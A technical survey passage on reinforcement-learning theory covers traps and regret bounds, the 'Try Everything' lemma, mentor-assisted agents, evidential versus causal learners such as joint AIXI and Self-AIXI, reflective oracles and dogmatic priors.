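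The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and an agent can miss out on a lot of reward while it learns. Suppose there are 101 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.99, and exactly one of the others gives 1 while the rest give 0. An agent that maximizes expected reward under its prior pulls the first lever every time and has a regret of 1 after 100 steps. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, so its regret is about 50.

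### When optimality gives sublinear regret

Leike and colleagues also prove that asymptotic optimality in mean gives sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable. An environment is recoverable if

the largest value, over all policies π, of | E*[V*(hₜ)] − Eπ[V*(hₜ)] | → 0 as t → ∞

Here hₜ is the history before step t. E* is the average over histories the optimal policy would have produced, and Eπ is the average over those π would have produced. We let an arbitrarily bad policy run until step t, switch to the optimal policy, and measure how much value the bad start lost. In the original two-door problem the difference is 1 at every t, because a policy that entered the bad room can never earn anything.

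Under this condition, a learner that is optimal in mean gets nearly the best value available from its own position, which is nearly equal to the best value available from the position the best policy would have reached. Leike and colleagues need three conditions on the discount weights to turn this into a statement about undiscounted regret. The weights must all be positive, since what happens at a step with weight 0 doesn't count toward the agent's objective. They must decrease steadily, or the agent might take its worst actions at the steps that count least. And the effective horizon must grow more slowly than time, because otherwise the agent could explore for a fixed share of its lifetime.

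Geometric discounting meets these three conditions but makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. Suppose the bad room in the example instead pays 0.1 per step and the way back takes 22 steps. With γ = 0.9, staying has a value of 0.1, while leaving has a value of 0.9²² ≈ 0.098. Even an agent that knows everything about the building therefore stays in the bad room, and its regret grows by 0.9 per step.

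Leike and colleagues suggest weights of e^(−√t)/√t, which make the agent more patient over time. The agent then values setting out for the good room at about 0.35 at step 100, 0.90 at step 10,000 and 0.99 at step 1,000,000. The value lost in recovering tends to 0, so the same building is recoverable with these weights. They also note that, more generally, a world with finitely many states is recoverable if its states are suitably connected and the effective horizon grows without limit. Under these assumptions, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret, though again no rate is known.

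### The price of trying everything

Traps remain a problem for an asymptotically optimal learner because it has to explore them. Leike and colleagues remark that a trap might contain hidden treasure. Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem based on this remark for agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value doesn't approach 1, the maximum. Suppose an agent keeps coming to the edge of a cliff. It has jumped ten times, survived, and resolved never to jump again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has experienced but gives it maximal reward forever after the eleventh jump. In that environment, the agent forgoes a fixed amount of value every time it walks away from the edge, so it isn't strongly optimal there. A strongly optimal agent must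 therefore jump again, and the same argument applies after that jump and every later one. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma. It covers every finite, computable course of action in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

If each jump kills the agent with a probability of at least 0.01, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is below 0.7 per cent, and it will eventually die with probability 1 if it keeps jumping. It can avoid this only if the opportunity to jump disappears. The theorem covers any event. With probability 1, either the event happens or the agent eventually stops getting recognizable chances, above some fixed probability, to bring it about. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such chances incapacitated. The result for a weakly optimal agent is slightly milder, because the agent may keep some chances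 provided that they become rare.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has no means of destroying itself "incapacitated". That is a strong word for an agent that has been fenced off from a cliff, but they defend it by pointing out that ordinary tools are dangerous. Even a pen can be used for suicide, as mental hospitals recognize, so an agent with no means of self-destruction would have lost many other abilities. This seems right for an agent active in the world, and they concede that it doesn't apply to a chess program.

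The proof relies on hypotheses that no sensible person would give much weight, such as a world in which the eleventh jump leads to paradise. They matter because asymptotic optimality requires the learner to succeed in every environment of the class, however unlikely. The theorem therefore seems to me mainly a reason to give up that requirement, and Cohen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, which meant accepting that he might be missing something wonderful.

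An agent that maximizes expected reward under its prior can make the same decision. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, its probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. With γ = 0.9, trying again is worth at most about 0.46, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent never does. It isn't asymptotically optimal, and with a badly chosen prior it might have stopped much too early.

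### Asking for help

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues sort the known ways around the Heaven or Hell problem into three groups. The first assumes that the agent can recover from every error. They put asymptotic optimality in this group because past errors don't count against the agent under that criterion. The second gives the agent prior knowledge, such as a policy known to be safe. The third lets the agent ask someone for help.

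Kosoy's agent can delegate any action to an advisor. It then sees which action the advisor took and what happened. In the two-door problem, if the advisor knows which door is good and never enters a trap, a single delegation reduces expected regret from T/2 to 0, because the advisor walks through the good door.

The general theorem assumes that the advisor is "sane" in every state, meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-run value and that it takes an optimal action with a probability above some ε. In a world without traps, even an advisor that acts at random is sane, so an agent that always delegated could have linear regret. Kosoy's agent therefore has to learn too, which it does with a form of Thompson sampling over a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. Before taking an action, the agent checks whether every hypothesis it still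 considers allows the advisor to take that action in the current state. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent delegates. It also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, because a single improbable hypothesis could otherwise keep it delegating forever.

With a geometric discount factor γ, the agent's effective lifetime is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proves that regret grows no faster than the ¾ power of this lifetime and that, with high probability, the number of delegations grows like the ¼ power. If we ignore constants, a lifetime of 10,000 steps gives a regret bound of 1,000 and 10 delegations, while a lifetime of 100 million steps gives a regret bound of 1 million and 100 delegations. The bound on regret per step therefore falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

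However, the regret bound grows roughly like N^1.5 with the number of hypotheses N, so a list a hundred times as long makes the bound about a thousand times as large. The proof requires finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, with the true hypothesis on the list, and the agent must set its parameters for a discount factor fixed in advance. The proof also relies heavily on the advisor's sanity. If the advisor picked the wrong door one time in ten, an obedient agent would have an expected regret of T/10, which is again linear in T.

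Cohen and colleagues propose a related agent, Mentee, for general computable environments. Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor, and defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to 0. The mentor needn't be good at the task, but someone has to trust the mentor not to do anything terrible. Unlike Kosoy's bound, this result doesn't limit how much the agent loses while learning.

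### Help without a list of possible worlds

The agents of Kosoy and of Cohen and colleagues update a probability for every hypothesis, which is impractical in a complicated world. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead rely on an assumption they call local generalization. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, copying it in another can raise the risk of catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot.

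Plaut, Zhu and Russell also ask for more than sublinear regret. Suppose an agent runs a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe at each of 10,000 steps. Its regret of 100 is small relative to the number of steps, but its chance of surviving them all is about 10⁻⁴⁴. The researchers therefore want the total risk, beyond what the mentor would have run, to tend to 0 as the planned number of steps grows, which they call subconstant regret.

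Local generalization alone doesn't make this possible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often can have arbitrarily bad regret, even if the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty. The mentor's policy must also come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class of policies "operate if the spot is larger than c", with c unknown, is simple in one respect, but an adversary could force mistakes forever by always choosing spots close to c. This class is learnable if no single size, or narrow range of sizes, can come up too often. Some other classes are learnable even when an adversary chooses every case. For both situations, they give an algorithm whose excess risk and rate of asking both tend to 0.

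The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in worlds with infinitely many states, some of which the agent can't come back from. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent looks for the most similar earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that state is similar enough to the current one, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it asks for help. It also asks at random from time to time to train the algorithm that proposes actions, and it never uses the rewards.

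Regret here compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so if the mentor would have gone to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the full difference in reward counts. The key step in the proof is that an unrecoverable error loses the agent at most the reward from the T remaining steps. Regret is therefore at most (T + 1) times the bound on excess risk, so it is sublinear in T if that bound tends to 0.

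If it takes n numbers to describe a state, regret and the number of questions both grow roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent asks about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n = 1, and about 530,000, or more than one every two steps, when n = 10. With n = 10, it would need about 10⁴⁴ steps to bring the average down to one question per hundred steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, full observation of the current state, and knowledge of the class that contains the mentor's policy.

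Kosoy's agent can outperform a mediocre advisor, as long as the advisor sometimes takes the best action. Plaut and colleagues only guarantee that their agent does nearly as well as the mentor, but their result doesn't require a finite world or a list of hypotheses about it.

### Whether the decision theory matters

None of these proofs depends on whether the agent is causal or evidential. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to any asymptotically optimal policy, whatever reasoning produced it. Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't calculate expected rewards. Thompson samplers and Kosoy's agent do plan, but under each of their hypotheses the next percept depends only on the history and the current action. No hidden state influences the action in a way that the history doesn't show, so the causal and evidential versions of these agents make the same plans.

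This also limits what the theorems cover. A predictor that forecasts from the agent's past choices is an ordinary environment, because those choices are part of the history. It is also a trap if an early decision to take both boxes makes it predict two-boxing forever. If the predictor instead reads the agent's policy, it is not an ordinary environment, because the percepts then depend on the policy as well as the history. If a Thompson sampler draws a hypothesis that includes a hidden forecast, the optimal policy for that hypothesis is ambiguous, because causal and evidential agents would disagree about it.

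Hidden states can mislead an agent even without a predictor. Suppose an agent faces a long series of paired doors, with a good room and a bad room randomly placed behind each pair, and its advisor can see through the doors. The advisor always chooses the good room, which is on the left half the time. An agent that treated the advisor's choices like its own would conclude that both doors are safe, stop asking the advisor, and enter the bad room with probability ½ at the next pair. Kosoy excludes this case by assuming that an action has the same effect whether the agent or the advisor chooses it, and Plaut and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the agent observes the whole state. A causal or evidential agent could avoid the mistake if its model distinguished the advisor's choices from its own.

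An agent that does this needs beliefs about how it makes choices as well as about their consequences. Meulemans and colleagues study learners that predict their own actions together with their percepts, so that an action can be evidence about the rest of the world. The guarantees for Thompson sampling and delegation don't automatically apply to such learners, because the proofs of those guarantees assume that the agent has nothing to learn about itself.

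## Learners that treat their own actions as evidence

An agent may have practical reasons to predict its own actions. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits and make the robot misbehave. A robot that assumes it controls all its future actions will keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. If the robot instead predicts its actions from experience, it can learn to stay out. But once a learner predicts its own actions, those actions can also change its beliefs about the rest of the world.

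### AIXI and joint AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, makes no predictions about its own actions. It is the Bayes-optimal agent for a mixture of all the environments that a computer program could simulate. The prior favours simple environments. If the shortest program for an environment is K bits long, its weight is about 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. Every candidate environment ν takes the actions as inputs and gives a probability for the percepts, ν(e‖a). After a history h with actions a and percepts e, AIXI's weight for ν is

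w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(e‖a) / Σ w(ν′) · ν′(e‖a)

where the sum runs over all the candidates ν′. An action can affect this weight only through the percepts that follow it. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him.

Their alternative, joint AIXI, uses one universal distribution, ξ, for actions and percepts together. Each hypothesis νᵢ is now a program that generates the whole history, including what the agent does. When the agent considers action a after history h, the weight of νᵢ is

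wᵢ(h, a) = wᵢ · νᵢ(h, a) / ξ(h, a)

Here νᵢ(h, a) is the product of the probabilities that νᵢ assigned to every past percept, every past action and action a. A hypothesis therefore gains weight by predicting the agent's actions well, as it does with percepts. Because the action under consideration also counts, the agent has different beliefs about the world for each of its options. This is the action-evidential rule with hypotheses in place of hidden states.

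### A learner with two hypotheses

Suppose a learner assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to each of two hypotheses, G and B. Action b pays 1 under G and 0 under B, while action a always pays 0.4. The hypotheses also describe the learner itself, which takes b with probability 0.1 under G and 0.9 under B. For simplicity, assume the learner cares only about its next reward.

Taking b would lower the probability of G to (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1, so the evidential value of b is 0.1 and the learner takes a. Taking a is evidence for G and raises its probability to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. At the next step, taking b would lower the probability of G to (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5, so the evidential value of b is now 0.5 and the learner tries it.

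| Step | Probability of G beforehand | Value of b | Value of a | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | a |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | b |

The trial shows whether G or B is true, because b gives a reward of 1 only under G. A learner like AIXI, with the same two environments and equal weights, would value b at 0.5 from the start and try it at step 1. If G is true, the evidential learner gets 0.6 less reward because of its delay. If B is true, the delay makes no difference, since both learners lose 0.4 once, when they try b.

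The evidential learner changed its beliefs about b without receiving any information about b. Action a gives a reward of 0.4 under both hypotheses, so the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 came entirely from the learner's observation of its own choice. That choice was not evidence for either hypothesis, because the learner's rule makes it take a at step 1 whether G or B is true. Both hypotheses describe an agent that chooses at random, so neither is true of this learner, and realizability fails for the actions even if it holds for the rewards. The mistake happens to lead to a useful experiment here, but with other numbers a similar mistake can keep a learner from ever trying b.

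### When actions carry no evidence

The two hypotheses combine a claim about the environment with a claim about the agent. Under G the agent is shy of b, and under B it is bold. Suppose the learner also considers the other two combinations, a bold agent under G and a shy agent under B, and gives all four a probability of 1/4. Then

P(G | b) = (¼ × 0.1 + ¼ × 0.9) / (¼ × 0.1 + ¼ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.1 + ¼ × 0.9) = 0.5

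Taking b is still strong evidence that the agent is bold, but it is no longer evidence about the environment. The learner values b at 0.5 and tries it immediately, as AIXI would.

This holds whenever the prior treats the policy and the environment as independent, so that the weight of each pair is a product, w(ν) · ω(π). Write π(h, a) for the probability that policy π gives to all the actions in the history and to a, given the percepts. Adding up the weights of all pairs that contain the environment ν gives

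w(ν | h, a) = [w(ν) · ν(e‖a) · Σ ω(π) · π(h, a)] / [Σ w(ν′) · ν′(e‖a) · Σ ω(π) · π(h, a)]

The sum over policies is the same in the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, leaving AIXI's weight for ν. Under this condition, a joint learner has the same beliefs about the next percept as a learner that takes its actions as given. If the two also plan in the same way, they make the same choices.

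A universal prior over whole histories doesn't meet the condition. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior there is always some mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment, which may contain other agents. This happens because the prior favours short programs, and a program that generates two similar agents can reuse most of its code, so it is shorter than one that generates two unrelated agents.

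Randomisation also stops the action from being evidence about the hidden state s. Suppose the agent chooses by tossing a coin that it knows s cannot influence. Then μ(a | s, h) is the same for every s, so choosing a does not change the agent's belief about s. The probability of each percept conditional on a therefore equals its probability under an intervention that sets a. In the example with two hypotheses, a fair coin would raise the first value of b from 0.1 to 0.5.

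If the agent sometimes lets a coin choose its action, it needs to know when the coin is deciding. Suppose the coin decides one time in five and the agent otherwise acts as before. The probability of b is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 under G and 0.82 under B, so b is worth only 0.18. If the agent knows that the coin is deciding this time, b is worth 0.5. Even then, as with the kittens, the agent has to assume that b has the same effects whether or not a coin selects it.

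### The tickle defence as a claim about self-knowledge

According to the tickle defence, self-knowledge can do the same work as a coin. In his version of the defence, the philosopher Ellery Eells assumed that a hidden cause C can influence a rational agent's action only through its beliefs and desires. Let T be a complete description of those beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes out the argument:

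P(a | T, C) = P(a | T, not C), and therefore P(C | T, a) = P(C | T, not a)

The second equation follows from the first because probabilistic independence is symmetric. An agent that knows T learns nothing about C from its own action, so its evidential values equal its causal values. Eells called T a "metatickle" and thought that a sophisticated agent always has access to one, even when it notices no urge.

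But an agent's beliefs about what it will do change while it deliberates. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) points out that Eells didn't properly explain how the agent arrives at T. Brian Skyrms had modelled the process for Newcomb's problem. In his model, the agent's probability p of taking both boxes rises when taking both has the higher evidential value and falls when taking one does. Meanwhile, the agent learns about its own inclinations, so the gap between P(full | one box) and P(full | both boxes) closes as p approaches 0 or 1.

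With the usual payoffs, the two actions are equally good when the gap is 0.001. Suppose the gap is 3.2 × p × (1 − p), which is 0.8 for a completely undecided agent. That agent starts to favour one box, and p falls until it settles at about 0.0003. If p fell any further, the gap would drop below 0.001 and taking both boxes would look better, which would push p back up. So the agent ends up almost certain to take one box, which isn't what Eells wanted.

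Huttegger objects that an agent has no reason to stop examining itself just because two actions look equally good. In his model, the gap keeps shrinking as the agent deliberates, whatever the value of p. Once the gap is below 0.001, taking both boxes has the higher value, and p rises to 1. The evidential agent then agrees with the causal one, even if it strongly favoured taking one box at first.

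David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought decision theory should also advise agents that lack self-knowledge. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best versions of the two theories. He concedes, though, that the gap between the theories may never close if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does. He regards such an agent as compromised, because something other than its beliefs, desires and decision rule influences its choice. A learner that is still uncertain about its own policy is in much the same position, and it has to act before it can find out what that policy is, so "compromised" may be a fairer description of a person facing Newcomb's problem than of such a learner.

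Khan shows that closing the gap doesn't always produce agreement. In Death in Damascus, Tereza can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and she will die if Death has correctly forecast where she will be. Survival is worth 10 and fleeing subtracts 1. A causal agent is torn, because any inclination towards one city is evidence that Death will be there. In some models, it settles on a probability of fleeing slightly below one half. An evidential agent might start with a probability of 0.99 that Death is in whichever city it chooses. In the version of Huttegger's model that Khan finds most plausible, its two conditional probabilities converge to 0.5, and it stays. Both agents end up with probabilities that don't depend on the action, but the causal agent's probabilities differ from the evidential agent's.

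### What joint AIXI learns about its percepts

Joint AIXI can't rely on self-knowledge because its hypotheses are programs, and its own choices are too hard to compute for any of those programs to generate. Wyeth and Hutter therefore make no assumption about where the actions come from. They treat the actions as an adversary's choices and ask what the learner can predict in the worst case.

Wyeth and Hutter's first result concerns perhaps the simplest environment, in which each percept copies the latest action. They show that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's distribution assigns the run of copies a probability that tends to 0 as the run gets longer. A person would notice the pattern after a few steps, and so would AIXI, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses. If that hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1,024, AIXI's mixture never assigns the run a probability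 below 1/1,024, however long the run is.

Joint AIXI's distribution therefore doesn't dominate AIXI's mixture. One distribution dominates another if it gives every sequence at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability the other gives it. Learning theorists rely on dominance because it limits total error. A learner that always gives the true sequence at least 1/1,024 of its true probability can lose no more than 10 bits of predictive accuracy over its whole life, so its predictions have to become good. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate joint AIXI's distribution either, because a learner that treats actions as evidence should sometimes predict better.

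In their second, more encouraging result, Wyeth and Hutter rescale the universal distribution's probabilities for the possible next symbols so that they add up to 1 at each step. Without rescaling, the probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some programs run forever without producing another symbol. In any deterministic environment, the rescaled distribution's probability for the correct next percept tends to 1, whatever the actions are. The copying environment is deterministic, so the failure in the first result came from the probability that the original distribution kept leaving for no symbol at all, not from expecting the wrong symbol. Whether rescaling also helps in environments that involve chance is an open problem.

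We can't infer from either result how joint AIXI would behave if it chose the actions itself. The sequence that defeats it can't be computable, and joint AIXI may never produce such a sequence. The positive result covers every sequence of actions, but it only concerns the percepts that follow the actions actually taken. Suppose lever a always gives a reward of 0.4 and lever b always gives 1, but the learner believes that b gives 0. It pulls a forever, predicts every reward correctly, and gets 0.6 less than it could at each step.

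AIXI has this problem too. An agent is self-optimizing if its average reward approaches that of an agent that knows the environment. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains that no universal model can be self-optimizing in general. One reason is that in some classes of environments, such as the one with the two doors, no single policy can succeed in every environment. A Bayesian mixture agent is self-optimizing in other classes, such as ergodic Markov decision processes, where no action permanently cuts the agent off from the rest of the environment. So even if joint AIXI predicts as well as AIXI, that doesn't guarantee good choices.

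Wyeth and Hutter also mention a compromise that keeps the joint hypotheses but updates their weights based only on how well they predict percepts. The resulting mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's. They call the compromise "rather fascinating" because it seems to give some weight to both decision theories but evaluates them by causal standards.

### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI has difficulties because its hypotheses don't include its own behaviour. Adding more computable hypotheses won't fix this, because an agent that could run a perfect prediction of itself could also do the opposite of what it predicted. In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano got around this problem by using randomness.

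A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program T output the symbol α with probability above p?" T may use random bits and consult the same oracle. For each program and symbol there is a threshold q. The oracle answers yes if p is below q and no if p is above q, but it may answer at random if p equals q. If T always halts, q is the probability that T outputs α. If T sometimes runs forever, the oracle divides the probability that T never halts among the possible symbols.

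Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output α with a probability above ½, and then outputs α only if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, it would be wrong because the program would never output α, and if it always answered no, it would be wrong because the program would always output α. The oracle therefore answers yes half the time. The program then outputs α with a probability of exactly ½, the only case in which the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

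Reflective oracles make it possible to define a class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Game theorists call the challenge of finding such a class the grain of truth problem. Each player's beliefs must give some weight to what the other players will really do, even though those players are reasoning about the first player in turn. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) used reflective oracles to solve it for unknown games. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives more complete proofs and adds the case of Bayesian players in a known game. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means an ordinary program can produce approximations that converge to the oracle's answers, although the program cannot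 determine how close they are.

Wyeth and colleagues prove two convergence theorems:

| | Known game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| Type of game | computable and infinitely repeated | any computable game |
| Players | Bayesian, with beliefs over the oracle class | Thompson samplers over the oracle class |
| Result | play comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium | the probability that each player's policy is an ε-best response tends to 1 |

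In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. The second theorem needs Thompson sampling because a purely Bayesian player may stop exploring too early.

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If either player's choices were predictable, the other could win every round, so both can predict each other and play well only if they randomise. Bayesian players with these beliefs eventually come close to choosing each side half the time, if they care little about later rounds. They randomise because the two sides come to look equally good, and the oracle can break the tie at random.

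All the players must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify this assumption for people who reason about each other. The assumption seems much more natural for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment.

### Self-AIXI

Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It has a mixture of environments, which it updates on its percepts, and a mixture of policies, which it updates on its actions. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will afterwards behave as its mixture of policies predicts, and doesn't search through long plans.

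Because Self-AIXI's weights for policies and environments are independent, its actions give it no evidence about the environment, but they can give it evidence about its own future behaviour. If an agent doesn't know whether it is shy or bold, taking a bold action now will make it expect to take more of them later, and this affects the value of taking one. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one equation in the original paper leaves out this update on the latest action. Taken literally, that equation would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal agent that plans one step ahead, which they think was probably not intended.

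*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes the main result as showing that Self-AIXI converges to the same value as AIXI under suitable assumptions, though it must still explore enough. The assumptions are demanding. One is that the mixture of policies includes Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and colleagues gave no example of a class that meets this condition, but Wyeth and colleagues have since supplied one using a reflective oracle.

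Catt and colleagues also require the agent to be "reasonable off-policy", which in effect means it has to know how it would behave after actions it never takes. For example, an excellent swimmer that isn't sure it would swim once it was in the water might never leave its island. Nobody has shown that any combination of policies and environments meets this condition, and Wyeth thinks the condition essentially assumes the conclusion.

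The guarantee holds again if the agent never stops exploring. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds a fixed probability ε of taking a random action, and proves that Self-AIXI then becomes asymptotically ε-optimal without the disputed assumptions. Wyeth makes a similar point about an agent that uses a reflective oracle to predict its actions and percepts jointly. If outside interference gives every action some fixed minimum chance at each step, the agent's estimates of its actions' values become correct, given how it will actually behave later. Both results require random actions forever, which is dangerous in environments with traps, where a single action can do irreversible harm.

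Wyeth also tried to replace exploration with self-trust. He argued that an agent is nearly optimal if it is almost certain that it will keep choosing by its own rule, but he has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof overlooked the possibility that the agent underestimates the value of actions it doesn't take.

Wyeth shows that, with a reflective oracle, one joint mixture and two separate ones each give every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. He concludes that the choice between them makes surprisingly little difference. That is true of predictions along the path the agent takes, but it needn't be true of the agent's actions. Suppose one learner considers the four earlier combinations of G or B with a shy or bold agent, and gives the original pairs, shy with G and bold with B, a probability of 0.49 each and the other two 0.01 each. A second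 learner gives all four 0.25. Their probabilities for any history differ by a factor of 25 at most. But at the first step, the first learner values b at about 0.12 and takes a, while the second values b at 0.5 and takes it.

### Embedded Bayesian agents

Meulemans and colleagues study embedded Bayesian agents without trying to make the evidence cancel. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions of both its actions and its percepts converge to the truth. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition and whose hypotheses include every computable universe.

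The difference from ordinary learners is clearest when similar agents meet. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player that defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. A causal agent defects, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Now let q be an embedded agent's probability that the other player will make the same choice as it does. The two values are

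cooperate: 3q

defect: 5 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 5 − 4q

Cooperating is better if q is above 5/7 (about 0.71). With q = 0.9, the expected payoff is 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. An agent that faces an exact copy of itself therefore cooperates. The agent can arrive at a high q without reading the other player's source code, because its prior already gives more weight to universes that contain similar agents, and it can learn more about the similarity from experience.

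The agents of Wyeth and colleagues converge towards best responses in the usual sense, which hold the other players' strategies fixed. Embedded Bayesian agents instead converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is within ε of the best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium in which the agents take the true similarities into account, but they prove convergence only to the subjective kind. Two agents that have always cooperated may each believe that if it defected, the other would too. Neither has tested this belief, so it can be false even though all their predictions have come true.

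## Beliefs that keep an agent from trying a better action

A false belief about an action is self-confirming when it persists because it keeps the agent from taking that action. The cooperating agents of Meulemans and colleagues think that if they defected, the other agent would defect in response. If they are wrong, their belief is self-confirming.

A self-confirming belief can lose an agent as much reward as a trap, but the better action stays available. The agent that always pulls lever a for 0.4, because it wrongly expects nothing from lever b, could switch at any step and earn 1 from then on. An agent behind the wrong door can't switch to anything better, so it counts as asymptotically optimal. The agent at the levers fails all three versions of asymptotic optimality, and its regret also grows in proportion to time.

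### The dogmatic prior

An agent can have the same problem as the one at the levers even if it considers far more hypotheses. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this can happen to AIXI, which considers every computable environment.

AIXI's prior weights depend on program lengths, which vary with the programming language. The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction. When a universal learner predicts a deterministic computable sequence of bits, the length of the shortest program for the sequence limits the number of errors, and changing the language changes that length by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. Unlike a predictor, which sees the next bit whatever it predicted, an agent sees only the results of the actions it took.

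The "dogmatic prior" can be built around any computable policy π. It gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, but that gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The theorem is that for every computable π, every universal mixture ξ and every ε > 0, there is another universal mixture ξ′ such that, after any history consistent with π, if the value of π under ξ is above ε, then π's action is the only optimal action under ξ′. The new mixture still gives every computable environment some weight, so realizability holds.

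Leike later adapted the proof to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture itself. He gives each environment a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π and punishes any departure, and he puts much more weight on the twin. A single pair is enough for an example. Let π be "always pull a" and let ε be 0.1. In the friendly world, a pays 0.4 and b pays 1. In the twin, a also pays 0.4, but one pull of b means a reward of 0 forever. The construction weights the two worlds in the ratio ε to 1, which gives the friendly world 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.091 and the twin 0.909. Then

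value of always pulling a = 0.4

value of switching to b = 0.091 × 1 + 0.909 × 0 = 0.091

So the agent pulls a and receives 0.4. Because both worlds predict this reward, the weights stay the same, even after a million pulls. If the friendly world is the real one, the agent has by then missed out on 600,000 in reward, although a single pull of b would have ruled out the twin.

The condition on ε matters because if a yielded only 0.05, the agent would expect more from switching (0.091) and would switch. But a smaller ε can keep the agent on a worse policy. Leike and Hutter conclude that, with a suitable prior, AIXI's value can come arbitrarily close to that of any computable policy, in every environment. For example, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first 29 steps carry more than 95 per cent of the weight, so a prior that makes AIXI copy π for 29 steps puts its initial value within 0.05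 of π's.

They also construct an "indifference prior" for agents with a finite lifetime. The programs in this prior scramble the agent's actions using a string of random bits, one for each time step of the agent's lifetime. The agent never knows what its next action will do, so all actions look equally good, and its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

Nobody would choose these priors on purpose. In an ordinary programming language, the twin needs extra code to describe π and the punishment. If that takes 20 bits, the twin has about a millionth of the friendly world's weight, and the agent will try b. I think the theorem shows that universality alone can't provide a guarantee. Excluding dogmatic priors would require a principled choice of language, and Leike and Hutter see no prospect of one. Milder pessimism is often enough to keep an agent from trying b. For example, an agent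 that cares little about the future won't try b if it expects b to yield 0.3.

The dogmatic prior affects causal and evidential agents in the same way, through their beliefs about what b would cause, because neither world contains a hidden state that influences the action. But an evidential agent can also fail to try a better action even when it is right about the effects of every action.

### The cosmic ray problem

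*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that is almost certain to take a worse action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays flipped bits in its hardware. If the agent learned that it was taking the best action, it would conclude that it was damaged and pay a significant sum to have itself reset. The best action can therefore look like the wrong choice.

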